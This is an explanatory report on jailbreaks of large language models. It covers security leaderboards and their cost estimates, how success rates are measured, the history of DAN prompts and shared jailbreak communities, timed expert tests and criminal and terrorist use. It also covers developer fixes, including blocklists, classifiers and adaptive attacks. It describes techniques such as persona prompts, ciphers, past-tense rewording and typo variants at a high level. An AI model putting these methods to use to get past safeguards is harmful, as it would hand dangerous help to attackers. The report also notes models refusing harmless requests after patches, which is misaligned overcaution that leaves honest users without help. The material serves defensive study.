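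However, filters alone do not explain which systems resisted universal jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol's system blocked less than 20% of plain requests about chemical, nuclear and explosive weapons, yet it had no universal jailbreaks in those areas either. The model's own refusals, or checks that act later, must have stopped the attacks. Grok's system blocked 39% of plain chemical requests but still had universal jailbreaks.

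Timm and colleagues also wrote a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which the leaderboard's tests apply. It requires that no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks can reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. If a model fails, its developer could make it more secure with publicly described defences that competitors already use. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks the standard doesn't cover.

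### What a universal jailbreak costs

FAR.AI published its results as prices, calculated in two ways. The simpler calculation divides the money spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives $24 for Grok in the cyber domain.

An average of this kind counts near-copies of a jailbreak as separate finds. It also does not describe what an attacker would do, since an attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to be sure that it works. The second calculation imagines someone who tests random combinations one at a time, first on eight requests and then, if at least half succeed, on about a hundred:

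cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

The formula gives a higher cost estimate if the successful combinations are near-copies, because an attacker then has fewer distinct weaknesses to find. Outside biology, the estimates range from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini. The $206 estimate for Grok is in the cyber domain and is more than eight times the $24 in the launch post. Prices for different models are comparable only if they come from the same calculation.

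No random combination worked against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the researchers calculated a lower bound on the cost of finding one that does. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would. At that rate, an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find one. This bound covers only random combinations of FAR.AI's building blocks, and an attacker with a better idea might spend far less.

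The launch post also said that a $58 attack on Grok drew out harmful information in every domain tested. If this claim refers to universal jailbreaks, the technical report does not support it, because none of the 1,500 combinations was universal against Grok 4.5 in biology.

These prices exclude the attacker's time and the cost of building the tools and replacing banned accounts. Timm and colleagues present them as a way to compare models, not as estimates of what a criminal would pay. Changing the assumptions altered the prices considerably but left the models in the same order.

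Even when a benchmark finds no universal jailbreaks, jailbreaks that work on only some requests may still exist. A combination of techniques that worked on a third of the requests would usually be eliminated at the first stage, even though each success would produce a harmful answer.

### Tests of newer models

Google and OpenAI have since released more capable models. For two of these, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds:

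| Model, November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

OpenAI's model did better than Google's here too. But the figures can't be used to judge whether either company has improved since July, because Gray Swan measured single attempts with its own attacks, while FAR.AI counted combinations that worked on most requests.

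The security company F5 also ranks models. Its *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 entered its security ranking at the top in August and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, in line with FAR.AI's results. But a newer model, Grok 4.7 High, is third in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. A developer's position in July may therefore be a poor guide to how its next model will rank.

None of these results measures how often a model refuses requests from honest users. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones on similar subjects, with more weight on the refusals. If the index counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would rank first.

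For the index, Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally without safety filters. A commercial model's higher score may therefore reflect a good filter rather than better refusal training.

### Why success rates from different papers do not compare

Maple and colleagues tried to reproduce the success rates that the inventors of some attacks had reported, but sometimes could not, partly because papers define success differently. Some count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal, some require a real attempt to respond, and others require an answer that achieves the harmful purpose.

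Suppose a model receives 100 jailbreak prompts. It refuses 40, gives vague or mistaken answers to 35, and gives useful answers to 25. The success rate is 60% if every answer that isn't a refusal counts as a success, but 25% if only useful answers count. The StrongREJECT paper uses the term "empty jailbreaks" for those that avoid a refusal but produce no useful content.

The judging method can also change the result. JailTrickBench relies partly on whether an answer begins with a typical refusal phrase, which can mistake an answer that apologises and then complies for a refusal. To count a jailbreak as successful, FAR.AI's judge required a helpful, relevant answer with enough of the harmful details expected for that request. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, it wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. FAR.AI's figures are therefore more likely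 to be too low, while the MLCommons judge tended to overcount successes.

Papers also measure success rates differently. A rate may cover single attempts, requests on which at least one of many attempts worked, or the best of several attacks. For example, past-tense rewording had a much higher success rate on GPT-4o with 20 versions of each request than with one. FAR.AI's check without jailbreaks counted a request as answered if any of ten tries succeeded, so its very low rates are more reassuring than the same rates would be for single tries.

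Some of the differences between attacks' measured success rates are due to chance. A model's answers, the prompts an automated attack generates and the judge's verdicts can all vary between runs of the same test. Small samples add uncertainty. If an attack works on 25 of 50 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from roughly 36% to 64%, so another attack that works on 30 of 50 may be no better.

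Most techniques also come in many versions, and a reported rate may describe only one. For each attack, Maple and colleagues tried the documented settings on about 15 practice prompts and kept those that worked best on three models. A less careful tester could choose a weak version and conclude that the technique no longer works.

The same problem affects comparisons between editions of a benchmark. The average gap fell from 19.8 points in MLCommons' previous test, from October 2025, to 7.57 in the new one. Maple and colleagues caution that this is not direct evidence that models have become safer, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed.

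### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken answer can be specific and convincing but wrong. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) tested whether jailbreaks make models less accurate, an effect they named the "jailbreak tax". Because weapons instructions are difficult and dangerous to check, they trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and then jailbroke them. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

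Timm and colleagues cite *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* as evidence that the drop in performance caused by jailbreaks disappears as models become more capable. If all jailbreaks caused such a drop, developers could worry less about the ones that get through.

The two findings are compatible. A weaker model that has to keep up a persona or decode a cipher may have little capacity left to answer the question well, while a stronger model can do both. The older result may still hold for small models, but developers of the most capable ones cannot assume that a jailbreak will make the answers worse.

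The judges for FAR.AI's leaderboard did not check whether answers were accurate, so some of the universal jailbreaks may have produced detailed but faulty instructions. Timm and colleagues think the differences between models are too large for this to change the ranking, and they plan to measure capability in later editions.

### What fixed attacks miss

Both benchmarks use attacks that their testers prepared in advance. MLCommons allows one message and one answer, with no images or tools. FAR.AI includes follow-up messages, but sends the same ones regardless of the model's answers. A human attacker would read the answer, notice any hesitation in it and try something else.

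Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because each requires its own search against a live model, which would have cost too much across thousands of combinations. But they note that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The leaderboard is therefore least informative about how well the models with the best results, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, would resist skilled attackers.

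Longer conversations can also expose weaknesses that single messages miss. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers got major chatbots to give information about biological weapons within five turns. No model resisted completely, and success rates reached 88%.

Fixed attacks also become less useful as tests once developers can train against them, so MLCommons and Gray Swan keep their test material private. This prevents outsiders from repeating the tests, although MLCommons lets authorised auditors and researchers examine its evidence.

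Gray Swan gets new attacks by running public contests in which people try to jailbreak anonymous models for prize money. In its November 2026 contest, attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant of the 24 models, and 11.4% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least resistant.

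## How quickly jailbreaks are found

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, users were looking for jailbreaks without pay, work that Gray Swan now pays people to do. They posted what worked on Reddit and the chat platform Discord, where researchers later collected it. These posts form the longest record of how people find jailbreaks. Timed tests by professional attackers give more reliable figures, but only a handful exist, and the evidence of criminal use is even patchier.

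### DAN and its rewrites

The best-known early jailbreak was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a prompt that told ChatGPT to play a different AI that had broken free of its developer's rules. Know Your Meme, a website that records internet culture, dates the first version to 15 December 2022. The electrical engineering student who wrote it told Business Insider that it took about an hour. Other users had been making deliberately "evil" versions of ChatGPT, but the student wanted a neutral one that ignored its restrictions, some of which seemed to block harmless content.

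Other people began rewriting the prompt almost at once. According to Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, DAN 2.0 appeared the next day because of problems with the original. Users then noticed that certain words in the prompt made ChatGPT drop the character. DAN 3.0 followed on 9 January 2023, around the time OpenAI cracked down on jailbreaks. DAN 5.0, posted on 4 February, included a threat that the character would cease to exist if it refused too often. DAN 6.0 and SAM, or "Simple DAN", appeared three days later. Including DAN 2.5, there were at least seven versions in under eight weeks.

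Vice compared the DAN jailbreaks to an arms race, with users writing a new version each time OpenAI caught up. When its reporters tried a DAN prompt, ChatGPT agreed to play DAN but declined, in character, to say the worst word it knew. DAN 6.0's creator told Vice that the aims included exposing political bias in ChatGPT and helping programmers improve it.

Some of this account of fixes and new jailbreaks is guesswork. OpenAI declined to comment to Vice, so users had to infer each fix from ChatGPT's refusals. Even without a fix, the model could by chance refuse a prompt on Tuesday that it had accepted on Monday. DAN 2.0 came only a day after the original and seems to have corrected faults in the prompt. DAN prompts also told ChatGPT to make up information it lacked, so a confident answer did not show that the model had any dangerous information.

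### A year of public jailbreaks

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, based on how the platforms' users had labelled them. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

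Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days. The most active account refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, moving from GPT-3.5 to newer models as they came out.

Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording and found 131 groups, which they call communities. About nine in ten contained fewer than nine prompts, and these lasted 42 days on average. The larger groups lasted 208 days on average. The researchers suggest that users keep sharing and adapting jailbreaks that work, while others soon vanish. The earliest large group, made up of the original DAN and its close variants, appeared in the collection from 8 January to 11 October 2023.

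To test the jailbreaks, the researchers combined five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups with 390 questions that OpenAI's policies forbade. They asked each question five times and counted a response as a success only if it answered the question rather than describing the subject in general terms. Without a jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of the questions about illegal activity. It answered 51.7% with an average jailbreak and all of them with the best. Five prompts succeeded at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

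A prompt can stay online after it has stopped working, however. The researchers therefore repeated the test on three successive versions of GPT-3.5:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Without a jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The rate without a jailbreak is high because the questions also covered subjects such as political lobbying and legal advice, which the model often discussed freely. The jailbreaks worked almost as well in June as in March, even though users had been complaining about fixes since January. The researchers tested versions that OpenAI offered to software developers, and the ChatGPT website may have had extra filters.

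The November version, by contrast, refused even to add one and one when the question came inside a jailbreak that no longer worked, which suggests that OpenAI had trained it to recognise the jailbreak prompt itself. But three jailbreaks from the smaller groups still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Adding typos to a tenth of the words in the most effective jailbreak raised its success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%.

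The collection also gives some idea of how long a jailbreak can exist before outsiders notice it. Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. One group of prompts, which the researchers named Anarchy, took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had asked one another not to share the prompts in public, to avoid detection.

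Even a large collection of prompts can miss the earliest version of a jailbreak. The earliest DAN prompt that Shen and colleagues found dates from 8 January 2023, more than three weeks after the date Know Your Meme gives for the original. Someone may therefore have found a jailbreak well before it surfaced.

### Later collections

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) examined how much public jailbreaks change. It used 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dating from February to December 2023, drawn partly from the collection by Shen and colleagues. The researchers trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months.

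That is a large increase for a company that relies on such a detector, but the detector still caught more than 94% of the jailbreaks. Most of the later jailbreaks must have resembled the early ones in some way. Piet and colleagues conclude that reusable jailbreaks evolve slowly enough for a detector to keep up if it retrains every week.

The result applies more to widely shared jailbreaks than to those of a skilled attacker. The dataset contains only single messages written by people, and the study assumes that attackers do not adapt to the detector. To imitate how jailbreaks spread, the researchers drew many of them from archived pages of a website where users voted on prompts, and chose popular ones more often. The prompts that users voted for may differ from those that attackers used.

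Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, studied 2.2 million conversations instead of shared prompts. Jailbreak attempts and conversations from the hacker convention DEF CON were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations by measures such as vocabulary, readability and predictability. Over time, users' messages stayed about as toxic, while the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and largely remained so. The paper argues against an endless arms race, at least with ordinary users, who seem stuck at a certain level of sophistication.

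Its definition of a jailbreak is crude, though. A conversation counted as an attempt if software rated the user's text as toxic, and as a success if it rated the reply as toxic too. An exchange of insults would therefore count, but a polite request for a poison recipe would not. This may explain an apparent conflict with Shen and colleagues, who found GPT-3.5 as easy to jailbreak in June 2023 as in March, since a model can become more polite without becoming less willing to answer forbidden questions.

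The models in these studies are long out of date. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 jailbreaks that online communities shared between January and May 2025. They rewrote each one in 71 ways and tested the results on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2.0% of attempts produced harmful content, ranging from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Another 44.9% got an ambiguous or partly compliant answer. The 43% of jailbreaks that came from Discord succeeded slightly more often than those from Reddit or the software site GitHub.

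The 2.0% averages over all the rewritings, many of which may have made a prompt worse, so it is not the success rate of the prompts as originally posted. The figures are also uncertain because a separate analysis in the same paper, covering 22,152 tests, gives success rates of 11% to 17%. Even so, a public jailbreak from 2025 seems to have been far less reliable than one from early 2023. This fits Franco's 2026 tests, in which ready-made disguises almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.

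Gasmi and colleagues designed their system to follow jailbreaks over time, but their results are a snapshot, so they don't show how long any of the jailbreaks lasted. Tracking jailbreaks has since become harder. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported in December that Reddit had banned one of the forums Shen and colleagues used, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, for breaking the site's rules. If its members moved to invitation-only groups, researchers and developers will see new jailbreaks later than before.

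### Launch-day claims

People now start looking for jailbreaks as soon as a new model comes out. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within 48 hours a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic disputed the claim. By 12 June, the US government had learned of a report that led it to restrict the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the report was that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

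The two or three days it took to find the jailbreak mean little without knowing what it achieved. Anthropic classed the bypass as minor because every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. However, a senior US official told Fox Business that the company had responded recklessly to problems with the release (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

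If a screenshot of a harmful answer is genuine, it proves that the model gave that answer once. It does not tell the viewer how many tries this took, whether the answer is correct or whether the same method works on other requests. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks asks for most of this missing information. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
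- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little skill and effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can get hold of it

Publishing the whole prompt lets other people test the middle two criteria, but it makes the jailbreak worse by the fourth. Withholding it has the opposite effect. In July 2026, Pliny claimed to have a universal method but did not release it. This was the responsible choice if the method worked, but it left outsiders with nothing to test. Without an independent test, the claim shows little more than that Pliny was confident in the method.

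Other results from that summer do not settle the question. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it could only report jailbreaks it knew about. FAR.AI also found none in its July tests, which did not include adaptive attacks.

### Timed expert tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, avoids some of these problems by timing its own experts as they look for universal jailbreaks. They measure success with questions about harmful subjects. AISI reports that it has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, and that the jailbroken systems answer nearly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

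The time this takes varies enormously. Davies, who leads the work, gives these approximate figures in a 2025 talk:

| What the testers compared | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Latest models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, on other harmful subjects and on biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

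People quote the first row most often because it shows a roughly fortyfold increase in half a year. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the subjects that developers defend most heavily, but the tasks differed. The tester needed only to find and apply a public jailbreak for the earlier model, but had to invent a new one for the later model. Part of the increase therefore came from developers closing off known methods, which is real progress but does not mean that inventing a jailbreak had become forty times as hard.

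The third row shows that such progress can be limited to one subject, since the model that took five hours to jailbreak on biology took ten minutes on others. Developers have built extra classifiers for biological weapons, and the institute adds that subjects with fewer legitimate uses may be easier to block without annoying honest users. Protection is uneven even within a single subject, and models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

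Testers got past the safeguards on open-weight models very quickly, and the developer cannot fix a copy that someone has already downloaded.

Davies found only a weak link between models' capability and their resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), using scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and results from a public contest that the institute ran with Gray Swan. Davies attributes the large gains in resistance to deliberate investment in safeguards, and says the institute has not seen models become robust simply by getting smarter.

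Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". The figures come from single searches by a small team of experts, and another team might have been faster or slower. A novice would probably need far longer. But seven hours is less than one working day for an expert, and once someone finds a universal jailbreak, other people can use it.

These timings cover models released up to October 2025. FAR.AI's results from July 2026 show that the gap between developers remained. In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 for about $210. Those costs exclude months of development, and the attack used accounts exempt from bans.

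Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve, at least where determined attackers have a reason to try. Creo and colleagues found no such escalation, probably because they observed different people. Most of the people in their data were ordinary users with little at stake, while the institute's testers have the job of looking for new attacks. Creo and colleagues warn that experts could develop stronger methods, which ordinary users might then copy.

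### Documented malicious use

People who want to do harm rarely need to discover a jailbreak themselves, since they can use a tool that already includes one. Shen and colleagues saw users begin in late 2023 to package jailbreaks with models and offer them as a service. By 2026, criminals could choose a more advanced product, a commercial tool for offensive hacking that a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim built on jailbroken Claude models, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*.

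"Pentest" is short for penetration test, an attack on a computer system to find its weaknesses. Security companies run these tests with their clients' permission, so there may be good reason for a model to help with some of the same tasks. It is therefore hard to tell from a hacking tool's existence how much of its usefulness depends on jailbreaks.

The most detailed account of terrorist use comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who studied the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. Juelich's 2026 report is based mainly on 57 interviews with 27 former members (Mohammed, 2026, *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*). The former fighters said that AI had helped the group make bombs, plan attacks and produce propaganda. They also said that foreign operatives had trained them to use chatbots, on laptops with software to encrypt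 data and hide their location (Chow, 2026, *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*).

The training matters for speed because a group with a knowledgeable instructor can start using a jailbreak on the day it learns of it, however long somebody else spent finding it. Coverage of the report describes an organised effort. Whitehead (2026), in *Nigerian Jihadists Have 'Institutionalized' AI Use for Bombmaking and Combat Tactics*, takes the word "institutionalized" from Juelich's findings. According to the headline of the Russian article *Террористы создали подразделения по работе с ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), the groups set up AI units and learned to get around popular chatbots' safeguards.

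Juelich's interviews make it much harder to treat terrorist use as hypothetical, but they do not quite establish that a real crime was possible only because of a jailbreak. Willison had not seen such a case by 2024. Former members can describe what they asked and how the group used the answers, but they may not know whether the answers were correct or whether the group's bomb-makers could have managed without them. They may also misremember, and some may exaggerate.

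The group did not need a jailbreak for everything it did with AI. *When Boko Haram Learned to Prompt* (Juelich and Field, 2026) mentions technical support alongside weapons design and tactics. A chatbot has no reason to refuse to help repair a laptop when nothing in the question shows that it belongs to a terrorist. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, December 2026) describes AI as part of both combat and daily operations. Better safeguards against jailbreaks would affect only part of that use.

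### Why the evidence points in different directions

In the same talk, Davies observed that someone who follows jailbreaks on social media could believe that every model is jailbroken within hours, while a reader of company papers may think the problem is nearly solved. Davies attributed much of the confusion to differences between subjects, developers and kinds of access.

Conflicting accounts of how easily a new model can be jailbroken can all be right. Suppose a developer has put most of its safeguard effort into biology. On the evening of the model's release, a user posts an offensive rant it produced. The developer's paper reports that the model withstood nearly all attacks in tests on biological weapons. Government testers then find a universal jailbreak for biology after five hours. The user attacked a weakly protected subject, the developer reported a success rate for a fixed set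 of attacks, and the testers kept changing their attacks until one worked.

Each source also publishes selectively. Hackers post their successes and seldom mention their failures, so their posts don't show how often attempts succeed. Companies choose which subjects to test and have a commercial interest in looking safe, though they also know their own filters best. The institute has tested models in partnership with their developers and helped fix the jailbreaks it found, so these may no longer work by the time the public reads about them. It also keeps most details secret.

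The sources measure speed differently. Launch-day claims are based on the hours since the model's release, during which thousands of people may have been trying at once, while the institute counts the hours its own experts spent working. If a thousand users each try for half an hour on the first evening, they spend 500 hours in total, so a jailbreak that appears the next morning may have taken far more effort than one that took an expert a whole day.

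Both measurements end when somebody reports a success, so they miss any jailbreak whose finder tells nobody. The Discord users who shared the Anarchy jailbreak kept it off Reddit for 142 days.

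## How developers fix jailbreaks and how long the fixes hold

Once a developer learns of a jailbreak, it can block the specific prompt or make the system resist every prompt of that kind. Blocking one prompt is quick but leaves the underlying weakness in place. The broader fix takes longer and usually makes the system refuse more harmless requests.

### Five kinds of patch

In ordinary software, a patch replaces faulty code. No particular line of code makes a chat model vulnerable to jailbreaks, so developers use "patch" for several different kinds of repair.

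The simplest fix is a blocklist. A program compares each message with a list of known jailbreaks and rejects any that match. This costs little to run, rarely bothers honest users and stops people who copy a prompt from a forum. If the filter requires an exact match, though, anyone can get past it by changing a few words. A looser match catches more variants but also blocks people who quote the prompt to discuss it.

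A developer can also retrain the chat model on examples of the jailbreak paired with refusals. The model then refuses close variants too, but it may still accept the same trick in a form the examples did not cover. It may also refuse harmless requests that resemble the examples, as Claude v1.3 did with role-play and GPT-3.5 with questions about the past. Retraining can change how the model handles unrelated tasks, so the developer has to test the whole model again before releasing it.

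Updating a classifier avoids that problem because it leaves the chat model unchanged. The classifier is also usually much smaller, so retraining it takes less compute. However, it detects only the subjects its developer chose, and an update that catches more jailbreaks tends to block more requests from honest users.

These three repairs work only if the developer has seen an example of the jailbreak. A provider can find jailbreaks that nobody reported by comparing conversations across many accounts, for instance when hundreds of people send nearly the same odd message on one day. Such monitoring often catches a jailbreak only after the first users have their answers, and it can miss one that a single careful person uses twice. The provider also has to store conversations, which is why Anthropic has a 30-day retention rule for Claude Fable 5. The company admits that the rule puts it at a disadvantage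 with customers.

Banning an account removes a user, but the jailbreak still works. Bans are effective against someone who needs thousands of tries to find a jailbreak, but much less so against someone who already has one and needs only a single short conversation to use it.

### Layers that fail together

Developers combine these measures, an approach known as defence in depth. Suppose a system has three layers and each misses 10% of jailbreaks. If the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

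0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Out of 1,000 jailbreaks, the first layer misses 100, the second misses ten of those, and the third misses one of the ten.

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 jailbreaks use a cipher that none of the layers can decode. Each layer still misses 100 in total, so a developer who tests it alone gets the same result as before. But those 50 jailbreaks get through all three layers, so the combined miss rate is about 5%, fifty times the rate calculated by multiplication. In the worst case, all three layers miss the same 100 jailbreaks, and the second and third catch nothing that the first missed.

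Layers of defense probably miss the same kinds of attack if the developer trained them on the same examples or if they all read only the text. Timm and colleagues recommend screening the request, the model's reasoning and the answer, and using the model's internal activity as well as its words. A layer that reads something different has a better chance of catching what the others miss. Checking whether it does requires testing the whole system, because each layer's separate miss rate doesn't show how often the layers miss the same attacks.

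### Learning from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a developer could defend a system after seeing only a few examples of a new jailbreak. They had a language model write many variations on each example and used these to update the defence in five ways. Fine-tuning a classifier that screens users' messages worked best. After one example of each jailbreak strategy, it cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on jailbreaks of the same kind, and more than 15 on jailbreaks that differed more from the examples.

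The fifteenfold cut matters more against an attacker who changes approach after a fix. It would bring a jailbreak that worked 60% of the time down to 4%. If tries were independent, the attacker would still have about a 50% chance of at least one success in 17 tries. The method therefore works best alongside account monitoring, which can make that many tries risky for the attacker.

Deliberative alignment aims to stop jailbreaks that nobody has seen yet. OpenAI trains the model to reason from written safety rules, hoping that rules will cover more situations than examples would. The company's 2024 paper tested this on the StrongREJECT benchmark, using the most effective tenth of the jailbreaks for each request. GPT-4o scored 0.37 and o1 about 0.9, where 1 means fully safe, and o1 also refused fewer harmless requests. Models trained without encoded or foreign-language examples still became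 more resistant to jailbreaks in those forms.

That is encouraging evidence against mismatched generalization, but a rule helps only if the model identifies the requests it applies to. Harmful requests phrased in the past tense usually worked on o1-preview, an earlier model in the series, because it often treated them as questions about history.

### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

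Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype system protected by its classifiers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). To win, participants had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single method. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying over two months, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power for a commercial product.

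The researchers then built a more practical version, which cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks to 4.4%. It raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack it in an eight-level challenge. Over about a week, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with the system. Four passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

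The second test was harder on the system because more people took part, but the system was also more lenient with honest users. Either change could have contributed to the successful jailbreak, so it doesn't show exactly how much safety Anthropic gave up for practicality. Still, the bounty result applied to a system that few customers would have tolerated.

Cunningham and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A lightweight detector screens every exchange by reading the model's internal activity. It passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more computing power and reads the question and answer together. The new system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic and adds about 1% to the computing power required. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that testers made 198,000 attempts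 over more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though they found narrower ones.

In February 2026, however, the UK AI Security Institute reported the automated attack that beat Anthropic's classifiers. CNAS believes this attack began a period in which jailbreaks are easier to find again.

### When the attacker moves second

Developers normally test a new defence against existing attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and design an attack to suit it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection this way. Their adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people beat every defence they faced.

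A near-zero success rate against a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. But the study doesn't show that commercial systems would fall as easily, because research defences generally aren't combined with other safeguards, and researchers aren't banned for repeated attempts. Anthropic's 1,700 hours of testing were also adaptive, since the testers could read each answer and change their approach. That testing is stronger evidence than a good score on old jailbreaks, though it cannot rule out a better attack.

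FAR.AI's July 2026 tests used fixed attacks and found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the most secure models tested. But by 3 August, a universal jailbreak had got the same model to help with cyberattacks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

### Old jailbreaks that still work

Some jailbreaks succeed because the developer has not made even the simplest fix. In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refused every plain harmful request. The testers then tried an unchanged jailbreak that had been posted on social media for an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on 100% of requests. *Security Stress Test* puts the effort required at about 15 minutes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so it could still give capable answers.

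FAR.AI accessed the model through DeepSeek's official service, where the company could have put the known prompt on a blocklist. DeepSeek can't do this for copies that people have downloaded. It can publish a better-trained version, but it can't recall the old weights or make anyone replace them, so a jailbreak for those weights will work for as long as somebody keeps a copy.

A developer may also mark a jailbreak report as resolved when the jailbreak still works. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of an article in IEEE Spectrum, describes a researcher who found seven jailbreaks with colleagues from a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University. The researcher reported the two that worked on Claude to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". Shortly before the company's stock market listing, the researcher tried one of them again with the same prompts, and it still worked.

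The researcher says Anthropic did not answer later reports. This is one person's retest of one jailbreak, and the company may have meant only that it had finished processing the report. But if the retest is accurate, Anthropic had not blocked the original text either.

Other fixes work but cover only one subject. Ten of the technique combinations that FAR.AI's expert designed were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two best performers, so the developers of those models at least kept this protection in the next release.

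Protection does not always carry over fully to a new model. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* found Fable 5.1 easier to persuade than Fable 5. Software companies guard against the return of old bugs by keeping a test for every bug they have fixed and running all the tests on each new version. Chat model developers could do the same with old jailbreaks, ideally with new variations, since a new model might recognise only the originals.

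### The Claude Fable 5 case

The best-documented repair of a single jailbreak came out of a dispute about whether the jailbreak needed fixing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. The main difference was that Fable 5 had stronger safeguards. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch.

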